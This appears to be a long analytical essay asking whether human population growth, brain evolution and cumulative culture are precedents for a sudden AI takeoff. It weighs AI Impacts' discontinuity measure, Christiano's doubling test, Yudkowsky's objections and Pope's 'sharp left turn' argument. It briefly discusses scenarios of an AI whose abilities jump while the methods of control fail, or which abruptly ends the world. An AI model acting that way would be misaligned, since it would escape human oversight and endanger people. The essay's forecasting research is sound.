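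The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress "moderate" and anything above that "large". They call a jump "robust" if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend, since a new point that misses a badly scattered trend isn't very surprising. They looked at 38 trends, mostly chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one large jump in 15 of them. Nuclear weapons represented a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

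The human population grew from one million to four million between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, which is two doublings at 145,000 years each. By AD 1 it had reached 170 million, another 5.4 doublings. At the old rate those would have taken about 780,000 years, but they took 10,000. The difference is a jump of roughly 770,000 years, about a hundred times the size of the one from nuclear weapons.

However, that calculation ignores the seven rows that Kremer has between 10,000 BC and AD 1. AI Impacts measures each data point against the one before it, and the researchers reconsider the trend as they go. After one jump they keep the old trend. After two in a row, they accept that a faster trend has begun. A third possibility is to forget the past altogether and take the trend from the single preceding interval. The three procedures give very different answers:

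| Earlier trend used | Largest jump between 10,000 BC and AD 1 |
|---|---|
| 300,000 to 10,000 BC, with no later rows | 774,000 years |
| The same trend, dropped after two jumps in a row | 69,000 years |
| The preceding interval only | 6,500 years |

In the second and third cases, the largest jump falls at 4000 BC. The last figure could also be about 13,600 years, with the jump at 5000 BC, because Kremer's two sources imply different growth rates for the end of the Ice Age.

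The measure therefore depends on how an imaginary forecaster forms her expectations. A forecaster who last looked in 10,000 BC would be enormously surprised. One who looks every thousand years and changes her mind slowly would be less surprised, and one who always expects the next period to resemble the last would be the least surprised. The second seems closest to how a sensible person would behave, because the third forgets earlier growth too quickly. The population was 190 million in both AD 200 and AD 400, so the third forecaster would expect no growth after 400, and the small rise to 200 million by 600 would count as an infinite number of years of progress. AI Impacts avoids this problem by letting researchers use their judgment.

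Measuring in years also inflates changes in very slow trends. If the trend is reset at every row, the largest finite jump in Kremer's table is 131,000 years at 25,000 BC, long before farming or industry. It appears because the population had supposedly grown about one and a half times as fast since 300,000 BC as it did before. From 1750 on, no row has a jump of even 30 years, although growth became more than a hundred times faster in absolute terms than at any time in the Ice Age. The jump at 25,000 BC depends entirely on Deevey's assumed densities, so it couldn't count as robust. The 774,000-year jump has a weak baseline for the same reason, though the baseline would have to be very wrong for a 42-fold rise in 10,000 years to look ordinary.

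The shape of the trend matters as well as its starting date. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts found that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, depending on the measure of size. AI Impacts normally assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow some other curve. Anyone who thinks human growth has been hyperbolic all along will object to that assumption and attribute the great jump at the start of farming to fitting the wrong curve.

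### Could anyone have extrapolated it?

That objection fits the test Barnett (2019) proposes in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, under which a development counts as continuous as long as one could roughly have predicted it by extrapolating past progress. His example of quick but continuous progress is the generative adversarial network, an image-making technique that produced poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved slightly on the last and used more computing power.

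A forecaster in 10,000 BC with Kremer's figures would have greatly underestimated the population in AD 1, which was 170 million. An exponential through the points for 300,000 and 10,000 BC predicts 4.2 million. A hyperbola with *B* = 1, Kremer's own model, predicts 4.5 million from the same two points and reaches 170 million about 84,000 years late. So the start of farming fails Barnett's test for continuity with either curve, although the jump is smaller with the hyperbola.

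A forecaster in 300,000 BC would have done worse. A hyperbola through Kremer's first two points reaches infinity in 200,000 BC.

Later forecasts come closer. A hyperbola fitted to the figures for 1500 and 1700 predicts 1.3 billion people in 1950, and an exponential predicts 960 million, while the actual population was 2.5 billion. The hyperbola is closer but still too low by nearly half, and whether that is "roughly" in line with the trend is a matter of judgment.

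These failures are easy to miss in the usual graphs. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots world output on a time axis where 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are evenly spaced. A straight line then fits the whole record very closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle ripples". But 2047 is the date at which Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity, and he needed data up to 2019 to find it, so nobody could have drawn that graph in 10,000 BC or in 1700. Roodman's own test on the nineteenth century showed that a curve can fit the whole record in hindsight and still have been a poor way to predict what came next.

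Barnett adds that in a continuous takeoff, no single project suddenly pulls ahead and creates an AI much more competent than any before it. By that standard farming looks less abrupt, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently over thousands of years. Whether human evolution as a whole meets this condition depends on who the competitors are. It does if they are groups of humans, since no group suddenly left all the others behind, but not if they are the other apes, since humans suddenly pulled ahead of them.

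### Jump, slope and clock time

Englander (2020), in *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, doubts that one word can cover all these meanings. He separates a jump from fast growth, and he also distinguishes the steepness of the curve from the amount of clock time that progress takes. He says that what counts as a large value of each depends on why one is asking.

How sharply the human population broke from its earlier trend is a poor guide to how fast it grew. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1 the break was sharper than at any other time in the table, yet the population grew by an average of 0.04% a year. At that rate a village of 100 people gains one inhabitant in 27 years. In the late twentieth century the population grew around fifty times as fast, and many people saw it double within their lifetimes. But growth had been speeding up for centuries, so the jump relative to trend was small.

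Englander cares about the distinction because it bears on whether people will see advanced AI coming, whether they will have time to correct mistakes, and whether one company or government could get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. He suggests that a sharp jump would presumably alert people, whereas they might get used to slow, steady progress and fail to notice it until too late. Early farming doesn't fit the first half of that suggestion well. It was a very large jump by the standard of the previous 290,000 years, but the slope was so shallow that nobody at the time could have noticed a change in the world's population. Slope and clock time matter more than the departure from trend to somebody who has to respond, while the departure matters more to someone trying to predict the future from old data.

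### A slow doubling before a fast one

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano proposed a test that needs no fitted curve. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The essay applies the same idea to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) generalized the test to any length of time. The general test is whether each doubling of output in *n* years came after an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less.

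The test is easy to apply to history because it uses a ratio, so *n* can be one year or a thousand. The next table divides the growth of the human population since 300,000 BC into doublings, again assuming steady growth between Kremer's dates. The last column shows how many times faster each doubling was than the one before.

| Population (millions) | Years to double | Speed compared with previous doubling |
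|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 158,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 132,000 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 8 | 6,200 | 21 |
| 8 to 16 | 1,010 | 6 |
| 16 to 32 | 1,070 | 0.9 |
| 32 to 64 | 900 | 1.2 |
| 64 to 128 | 510 | 1.8 |
| 128 to 256 | 1,280 | 0.4 |
| 256 to 512 | 610 | 2.1 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 110 | 2.2 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 43 | 2.6 |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | 49 | 0.9 |

Population fails the test twice, when it doubles from 4 to 8 million and from 8 to 16 million. It passes at every later doubling, including those during the industrial revolution. AI Impacts got nearly the same result for world output. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled within any earlier 4,000-year period. It most likely failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC too, but the researchers thought the records for that period were too sparse to be sure.

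Smooth hyperbolic growth passes the test easily. Each doubling takes 2^*B* times as long as the next, so when *B* is 1, a doubling in *n* years follows one in 2*n* years. A smooth curve passes for any *B* up to 2. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates *B* at only 0.55 for world output. A failure therefore suggests that something other than this steady acceleration took place.

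An abrupt change of growth mode is the obvious candidate for a discontinuity. In Hanson's account, the farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, so a clean switch from one to the other fails Christiano's test by a wide margin. But growth modes overlap, which can change the result. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI output is added to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as large, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, so the total almost doubled, and a little growth in human output makes up the difference. Output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and the test is just passed. If AI output quadruples every year instead,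 the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. The total has then risen by little more than half in the preceding four years, so the test is failed. Both growth rates would be astonishing, but one passes and the other fails because Christiano chose the number four.

Overlapping modes also raise the question of when a break happens. Roodman points out that in Hanson's formula, the growth behind every later economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and needed time to become large enough to measure. If so, farming grew at a steady exponential rate all along, without a break. This is hard to take literally. Hanson's farming mode became the largest part of the economy around 4856 BC, when there were about five million people. If the farming mode is halved every 909 years going backwards, it supports less than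 one person by 25,000 BC. The farming economy must have started at some point, and Hanson's formula can't show whether it started suddenly because the formula has no starting point.

The two failures rest on the least reliable figures in the table. To pass the test at four million, the population would have needed only one earlier doubling within about 25,000 years, and it may well have had one. If a drought had killed half the people on Earth, the survivors could have doubled their numbers in a few centuries. Kremer's rows for the Ice Age are at least 15,000 years apart, so they would not show a collapse and recovery that happened between them. Under a strict reading of the test, such a recovery would count as a slow doubling, and early farming would pass. AI Impacts found a similar case in world output after 1300, when growth followed a decline, and considered it a different kind of event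 from those the test is meant to find. The test could reasonably count only doublings that end at a record high. Early farming would then probably fail, though estimates of the Ice Age population are too poor to rule out a fast rise to a new record.

### Evolutionary rates depend on the interval

Long intervals can hide brief changes, a problem biologists have struggled with for decades. In 1983 the paleontologist Philip Gingerich compared more than 500 published rates of evolution and found that the measured rate fell as the interval lengthened. In laboratory experiments lasting a few years, animals changed hundreds of thousands of times faster, on average, than fossil lineages did over millions of years. Because measured rates depend on the length of the interval, this difference doesn't show that evolution has recently sped up.

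One reason is that most short-term change doesn't last. Suppose the average leg length of a lizard species fluctuates by about 5% with no long-term trend. Two measurements might differ by about 5% whether they were taken ten years or a million years apart. That is a rate of 0.5% a year over ten years, but only 0.000005% a year over a million. The measured rate is 100,000 times lower over the longer interval, even though the lizards changed in the same way throughout.

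Josef Uyeda and colleagues tested this in 2011 by combining measurements over 10 to 100 years with fossil evidence covering millions of years. According to Oregon State University's summary, local populations often change quickly, but the changes usually reverse or fail to spread through the species, and lasting changes tend to take about a million years to build up. The university gave the example that people are two or three inches taller than they were 200 years ago, but this doesn't mean they will be two or three feet taller in 2,000 years.

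In 2024, Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu proposed another explanation, that much of the pattern could come from noise. If every comparison contains an error of about the same size, dividing that error by a shorter time gives a larger false rate. Both explanations could be true, and both are reasons not to compare a rate measured over decades with one measured over millennia.

The first interval in Kremer's table is 700,000 years long, and the last few are ten years each. Growth rises from 0.0003% a year to about 2% as the intervals shrink, so part of the apparent acceleration might come from the shrinking. A real acceleration remains when the intervals are equal, since growth over the last 290,000 years was about ten times as fast as over the 290,000 years before. But that increase is much smaller than the several-thousandfold difference between the table's first and last rows.

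Punctuated equilibrium, which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972, raises the same issue about fossils. The theory holds that most species barely change for most of their existence, and that most evolutionary change happens in short bursts when a small population branches off to become a new species. In his introduction to Bintliff (1999), *Structure and Contingency*, Gould says that marine invertebrate species last perhaps five to ten million years on average, and that the bursts generally take thousands of years. A geologist sees such a burst as a moment, because a single layer of rock usually compresses at least that much time. Chris Paul notes in the same book that a species that evolved gradually over 10,000 years would appear within one bed of the chalk in southern England.

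That bed would cover the whole rise in population from four million to 170 million, so a geologist in the far future might conclude that farming villages and the Roman Empire appeared at the same time.

Coarse layers also hide failed attempts at farming. Ian Simmons, another contributor to Bintliff's book, observes that people could domesticate a crop in as little as 20 or 30 years and rarely needed more than 200. Archaeologists who work in steps of a thousand years would miss many groups that tried farming and gave it up, so the transition would look more sudden and more inevitable than it was.

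Punctuated equilibrium is more than an illusion of scale, however. Gould claimed that species change far faster during the bursts than between them, and that remains true whether one calls 10,000 years an instant or an age. Anyone can check it by sampling within single beds, as Paul recommends, and comparing the result with the long periods on either side. Human population growth supports a similar claim, that the population grew far faster than over the previous 290,000 years. That comparison is meaningful even though "sudden" means nothing without a timescale.

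### Choosing the test afterwards

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to arguments for continuity. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, he guarantees that however fast AI takes off, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He says some step in any process will be continuous on some level, and "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". For example, an almost critical pile existed before the first nuclear reactor became critical in Chicago in 1942, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful airplane, but these were not machines that flew at a fifth of its speed.

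He is right that continuity is easy to find in hindsight. A gradualist can measure human history by headcount, geographic range, tool complexity, brain size or world output, plot any of these on a linear, logarithmic or doubly logarithmic scale, and start the graph wherever it looks best. One of those graphs will be smooth. But someone who wants a discontinuity has the same freedom, and can count people only once every million years or compare a chimpanzee with an astronaut.

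The best answer is to fix the measure, the interval and the threshold before the event. Christiano did so for AI in 2018, and Yudkowsky said he would happily argue the other side, that world output won't double over four years before an AI is consuming the solar system. The two therefore disagree about what will happen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

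A fixed test is also less sensitive to random fluctuations. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* notes that it is hard to tell from economic data whether a departure from trend is a real discontinuity or noise, and adopts Christiano's test as a workable proxy. A few good years can push a modern economy's output above its trend without doubling it.

A test fixed in advance can still measure the wrong thing. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual path until an AI abruptly ends the world, in which case economic figures would give no warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues against using output to measure a takeoff. A comment there gives the example of American output doubling in 15 years, about the fastest it ever has, and then again in seven. An observer might not say until the end of those seven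 years that growth had perhaps entered a new mode. By Christiano's test the change would be perfectly gradual, but the observer could still have recognized it too late to act.

Anyone who proposes a test for discontinuity in human history already knows what happened, so the test can't be fixed in advance. The closest substitute is a test designed for another purpose. Christiano designed his for the future economy, and AI Impacts designed its measure for technologies such as ships and explosives. Both put a break in the human population within a few thousand years of the start of farming, and neither finds a reliable one earlier. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 300,000 years by then. The early figures are too crude to rule out an older break, but they don't support the idea that a change in the brain made the human population jump.

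## Was the sudden change in human brains or in culture?

Most of the difference between a modern city and a camp of Ice Age foragers is knowledge. City dwellers have much the same brains as the foragers, but they inherited the results of hundreds of generations of invention. But chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from each other, and they have no cities, so human brains must differ from theirs in some way that matters.

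The argument for a sudden AI takeoff works only if a small change in the brain produced most of humanity's power. If that power came from knowledge that people built up over thousands of years, a better mind would still have to wait for the necessary knowledge, unless somebody had already written it down. Both could be true, since a small change in the brain might have made people reliable learners, who might then have built up knowledge gradually. In that case, a forecaster needs to know whether AI systems already have the equivalent of that change.

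### Brain size

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chimpanzee brain has about 28 billion. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues got the human figure by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei, while the chimpanzee figure is an estimate based on brain size. If the number of neurons tripled at a steady rate over six million years, it doubled about every 3.7 million years.

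An average like that could include a sudden jump. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues looked for one using 285 measurements of cranial capacity, the volume inside the skull, from hominins of the last seven million years. They also used 431 estimates of body mass, because larger species tend to have larger brains. They separated growth within each species from differences between species. If brains had followed punctuated equilibrium, lineages with more branching points should have ended up with larger brains for their body size.

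Puschel and colleagues found no such effect. Brains grew relative to body size within species, and this growth accounts for the whole increase. The growth also sped up, from slow in *Australopithecus africanus* to faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. Body mass was missing for 184 of the 285 skulls, so the researchers drew plausible values at random from the same species. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different body masses, dates, family trees and labels for disputed fossils, and the result held.

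The study is good evidence against a sudden jump in brain size. Puschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback between brains and culture, technology or language, but they did not test that explanation. In their data, brain size increased fastest in Neanderthals, who died out, so a rapid increase evidently didn't guarantee success. Skulls also provide little evidence of how brains were wired, so the study doesn't rule out a sudden change in wiring.

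### The revolution that moved to Africa

Archaeologists once dated such a change to between about 45,000 and 35,000 years ago. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) notes that people in this period began to make more elaborate and standardized tools, including needles and drills. They also made art, carried raw materials over long distances and buried their dead with rituals. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed the change to a genetic mutation that reorganized the brain roughly 50,000 years ago, perhaps by making modern language possible. If he was right, human history contains the event that Yudkowsky's T-shirt slogan depends on.

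In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the revolution was mostly an illusion, created because archaeologists knew Europe much better than Africa. The supposedly new behaviors had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and in different places. Lewis and Laland mention African sites, about 90,000 to 65,000 years old, with abstract art, blades, barbed bone harpoon points and shell ornaments. The change looked sudden in Europe largely because people arrived there with skills their ancestors had developed elsewhere.

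Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence in 2023 and found that people in one region would take up an innovation, keep it for some time and then lose it, while people elsewhere did without it or invented it later. This pattern fits neither a single revolution nor a steady accumulation across the continent. Scerri and Will saw no direct link to a change in the brain and gave more weight to population size and contact between populations.

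Klein's mutation remains possible, because a change in the brain could take a long time to affect what people left behind. But the evidence no longer shows a sudden worldwide event for it to explain. The ancestors of the Khoisan had also begun to diverge from other populations well before 50,000 years ago, and the Khoisan learn languages as easily as anyone else. A decisive mutation at that date would have had to spread through all these partly separate populations.

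### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools show a much older change. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, investigated when toolmaking became too complicated for one person to invent. Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people pass between generations and improve until nobody could have invented it alone.

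Paige and Perreault counted the steps in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Paige compares them to the steps in a recipe. Scientific American reports that a sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps to make, while a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19. To estimate what toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture, the researchers also counted the steps in tools that nonhuman primates use, in toolmaking attempts by inexperienced people, and in flakes struck at random.

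| Tools | Steps in a sequence |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) calls the last increase in complexity rapid, and Paige and Perreault infer that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. The longest sequence grew from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years, a doubling time of about 1.5 million years. It then grew from seven to 18 in 600,000 years, a doubling time of about 440,000 years. The last increase was rapid relative to the earlier one, at roughly three times the rate, but complexity still took longer to double than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

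The longest sequence in a sample is also an unreliable measure, because it tends to get longer when archaeologists have more sites to choose from. An older article, *Complexity and technological evolution*, reviewed the data researchers had used to argue that technology grows more complex and found none that could properly test the claim. These sequences also cover only the stonework, so a count of 18 steps leaves out the spear shaft, the glue and anything the toolmaker said while demonstrating the technique.

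Several researchers agree with a late date for other reasons. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It gives the example of hafting (fixing a stone point to a wooden handle), often done with an adhesive that a learner could hardly work out by watching. Other archaeologists think cumulative culture began with the first widespread flaked tools, about 2.6 million years ago. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* finds that the risk, time and material that went into early tools are only weak evidence that their makers copied techniques from each other. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* similarly concludes that individuals could have worked out the earliest methods for themselves.

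Hominins therefore probably made simple stone tools for a very long time before their techniques built on one another. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that they began to flake stone about 3.9 million years ago, more than three million years before the long sequences. By 600,000 years ago, some of them had brains well over twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If Paige and Perreault have the date right, most brain growth came before the fast growth in technology. This makes it hard to explain everything by culture, because cumulative culture took off in a species that already had an unusually large brain.

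### Why a little more accuracy matters

Chimpanzees have traditions too. Lewis and Laland cite 39 behaviors, including ways of using tools and grooming, that are customary in some chimpanzee populations and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason. But chimpanzee traditions rarely seem to build on each other. Many researchers think humans differ mainly in how accurately they copy each other.

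Suppose one individual teaches a skill to one learner, who later teaches another, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chain lasts about 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, which is about 10 steps when *p* is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95, and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the life of the skill, which gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else.

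Accuracy matters even more for complicated techniques. If a learner has to copy every step correctly and has one attempt, the probability of getting *n* steps right is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the probability of getting each step right. With *p* at 0.90, a learner gets a three-step flake right 73% of the time but an 18-step tool only 15% of the time. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases these figures to 97% and 83%, which makes the 18-step tool much easier to pass on.

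These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because real learners get many attempts and can correct their mistakes. They also don't have to copy exactly for the skill to survive. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that learners who copy partly by trial and error may preserve a skill better than precise imitators do, because materials and surroundings vary.

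Lewis and Laland tested the idea with a simulation of a whole group's culture. The group starts with two of the ten simple traits that anyone could invent. At each step, either someone invents another simple trait, combines two existing traits, or modifies one, or the group loses a trait. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. Each run has 5,000 steps, and Lewis and Laland did ten runs for each combination of probabilities. They used the probability of loss as a stand-in for how accurately people copy each other, since accurate copying makes loss less likely. They did not model individual acts of copying.

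When more than half of all events were losses, culture often died out. At exactly half, a little could accumulate. When Lewis and Laland reduced losses to 40%, the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits rose sharply. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture. The combination rate accounted for 30% on its own, and the rate at which people invented simple traits from scratch had no significant effect.

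Any model of this kind will have a threshold near the point where gains and losses balance, so the location of this one isn't very surprising. Each event adds at most one trait or removes one, so if losses make up a share *L* of events, the average change per event is at most 1 − 2*L*. If 60% of events are losses, the group tends to lose traits until it has none. At 40%, it can gain up to one trait for every five events, or 1,000 over the whole run. Lewis and Laland also ran versions in which the four rates could vary independently, and loss was still the most important factor. But they note that nobody has measured how accurately different species pass on skills, so we can't use the simulation to determine how close chimpanzees or early hominins were to the threshold.

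Another simulation, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, found that large brains and social learning evolved together under a wide range of conditions if individuals already learned mostly from each other and copying was more than 85% accurate. If they started out learning mostly by themselves, which is more plausible, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate. The threshold therefore depends on how a species already learned, which may partly explain why other species have not crossed it.

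Laboratory experiments support the general idea. When each participant passes a design for a paper airplane or a basket to the next, improvements are more likely to accumulate if participants can teach or talk, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. Improvements are also more likely to accumulate in larger groups. Participants can improve designs without understanding why they work, as long as they copy the successful ones.

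A threshold for one skill need not produce a sudden change in a whole culture. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so as copying improves, a population would acquire lasting skills one after another, starting with the easy ones. The total number of skills would jump only if many skills reached their thresholds at about the same time, or if each skill made others easier to learn or invent.

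### Innovations that help people innovate

Some innovations help people make others. A sharp blade makes it easier to shape wood and hide, and writing makes it easier to keep and compare ideas. This can turn a slow improvement in ability into a sharp rise in technology.

As an example, take a population that invents one technique per century from scratch and forgets 10% of its existing techniques per century. Each existing technique also leads to new ones at a rate *a* per century. The number of techniques, *K*, then changes at this rate per century:

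d*K*/d*t* = 1 + (*a* − 0.10) × *K*

While *a* is below 0.10, the number levels off at 1/(0.10 − *a*). Above 0.10 it keeps growing.

| Rate *a* per century | What happens to the number of techniques |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.08 | Levels off at 50 |
| 0.09 | Levels off at 100 |
| 0.11 | Keeps growing, eventually doubling every 6,900 years |
| 0.15 | Keeps growing, eventually doubling every 1,400 years |

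The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The population's ability, *a*, rises slowly and steadily, while the number of techniques stays stable for a long time and then grows exponentially. If inventions such as writing raise *a* further, growth keeps accelerating even without genetic change. The most dramatic technological progress could then happen long after the last important change in the brain. The delay between the first modern humans and farming suggests that it did.

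### Fast for evolution, slow for culture

In an essay questioning whether humans are the most intelligent animals, Barnett used the role of culture to argue against a sudden AI takeoff. He observed that the rise of humans was fast by the standards of evolution but slow by the standards of culture. If a genetic change was responsible, there was time for only a small one, so it must have had a very large effect. AI developers who quickly made the equivalent change would then see a sudden jump in ability. But culture can change a great deal in tens of thousands of years. If culture was responsible, the change behind human power was probably large, and an AI would need to go through an equally large change to gain similar power.

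A reader objected in the comments that people could have become better innovators slowly and still become powerful quickly, because innovations help to produce more innovations. Saying that humans are better at learning from others doesn't solve the puzzle, because that ability also went, in a short time by evolutionary standards, from giving our ancestors little advantage over other animals to making them dominant. If a rapid rise means that a small change had a large effect, this holds whether the change was in inventing or in learning.

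The objection is sound, but Barnett could answer, as the reader recognized, that nobody can learn from a culture faster than its members discover things to teach. Early humans with slightly better memories or more patient teachers had very little to learn, and their descendants needed thousands of generations to accumulate more knowledge. Because of this limit, the human rise looked gradual to the people living through it. The limit would protect humans from an abrupt AI takeoff only if AI systems also had to accumulate knowledge slowly, but a community of AI systems might make and share discoveries much faster than people do.

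### Pope's one-time gain

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the most ambitious case that the sudden change was in culture. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent, but Pope thinks they shouldn't.

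Pope distinguishes the slow evolution of brains from the fast learning within each brain. If a brain makes two small updates to what it has learned per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the species' genes only once in that time. Pope says that in most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of it. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000, each generation keeps the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, and culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

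The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection, but nobody knows the true ratio. Pope considers the assumption of equality conservative because he thinks brains probably learn more from each update. However, most updates go into things that everyone learns anew, such as how to walk, and add nothing to the culture. If only one part in a million of what brains learn were both new and preserved, culture would still be about 1,200 times as fast. Pope's conclusion would therefore hold even if the estimate were far off, though the figure of 100,000 should not be taken literally.

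Pope's description of other animals is too stark, since chimpanzees also pass on some of what they learn. Humans preserve much more, and people still disagree about whether a small change in the brain was enough to make that possible. Pope can accept that it was. He argues that an enormous amount of learning had been lost in every generation, so any species that found a way to keep some would advance very quickly compared with the others. In his account, individual brains improved smoothly throughout, and only the ability to pass learning between generations changed suddenly.

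Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model on text people have already accumulated, rather than training millions of small models separately and deleting each one before it can teach the next. AI training therefore already includes the gain that humans got from culture, and developers cannot get it a second time. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture did for humans.

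Pope concludes that once we understand why humans rose so suddenly, and know that the reason does not apply to AI, human evolution should not affect our forecasts at all. He compares evolution to an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers who worry about explosions have nothing to learn from its record.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this went much too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he pointed out that the same standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, since people usually understand the mechanism behind a past case and it seldom applies directly to AI. He also changed the car example by supposing that the company with the landmines had come to dominate the market and built the most functional cars in the world.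 It would then be odd for its competitors to learn nothing from it. Pope replied in the comments that the example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have completely different causes, so that what happens in one is no guide to the other.

Pope's principle is reasonable if we are certain of the mechanism, but the archaeology doesn't justify that much certainty. If someone is 80% confident that culture explains the human rise in the way Pope describes, the other 20% includes the possibility of a threshold in the brain itself. Human evolution is then still some evidence for a sudden jump in AI, though much weaker than it would otherwise be.

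It is also unclear whether AI has already had the full gain from culture. The two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope allows look a lot like culture. AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems resemble people who work out better ways to teach, and AI systems that collect new training data resemble people who add to what their children can learn. Language models inherit a great deal of human knowledge, but what a model works out during one task is usually lost afterwards unless somebody saves it and gives it to another model, so in this respect models are closer to the other animals in Pope's argument than to the humans.

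In his 2025 review of the debate, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that AI training is not a close match for evolution, but he emphasizes that humans built up science and technology without anyone giving them the answers. They generated ideas, judged which ones made sense and used those to find more. Learning from text that humans have already written is different, and an AI that became good at the human kind of open-ended learning could still improve abruptly, even if it had started with all of that text.

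## Does having an ability matter more than using it?

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that the rise of humans is weak evidence for a fast AI takeoff, because evolution was not aiming at a species that would take over the world. More than two years later, in the 2020 LessWrong thread *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether anyone had criticized this argument. He called it moderately persuasive. He also thought it had been influential, perhaps more than such a brief argument deserved, and had seen very little public discussion of it.

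One reply pointed to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier response by the user tristanm, and another mentioned that a reading group had discussed the essay. In the most substantial reply, a commenter questioned whether humans emerged in a discontinuous jump at all. The commenter imagined that the first humans performed little better than other apes and used their greater capacity to plan and coordinate to become dominant only after a long period of cultural development.

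On this picture, humans had the capacity long before they became dominant. That suggests a defense of the jump that the commenter did not make. Even if human numbers and range grew gradually, the important break may have been the arrival of a species able to change the world abruptly, however long it took to do so. The same commenter suggested that AI might have a similar "capability overhang" in self-improvement. Machine learning researchers might be underrating how much progress they could make there because they were spending their time on other applications.

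Ngo's follow-up, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, presents the evolutionary argument as a claim about how capable humans became. Writing it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. tristanm's response also describes the argument in terms of capability, but its evidence is language, art, science and world domination, which are all things people did with their abilities. Anyone who claims that the ability came before these achievements has to say who had it and what they could have done with it.

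### Whose ability?

A latent ability is something that a person, species or system could do under suitable conditions but has not yet done. Which abilities count as latent depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable. Aristotle illustrates this in *On the Soul* with a child who has never studied grammar, who can know it only in the sense that humans are able to learn it, and a trained scholar, who can use it whenever he likes. Ice Age foragers could farm only in the child's sense, because nobody had worked out how.

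In one sense, a person has an ability if they could learn it from good teachers. A group has it if its members could do it with the knowledge and tools they already have. A lineage has it if some of its later members will eventually do it. A forager 50,000 years ago could probably have learned to fly an airplane. Her band could not have smelted copper, let alone built an airplane, but her lineage eventually did both.

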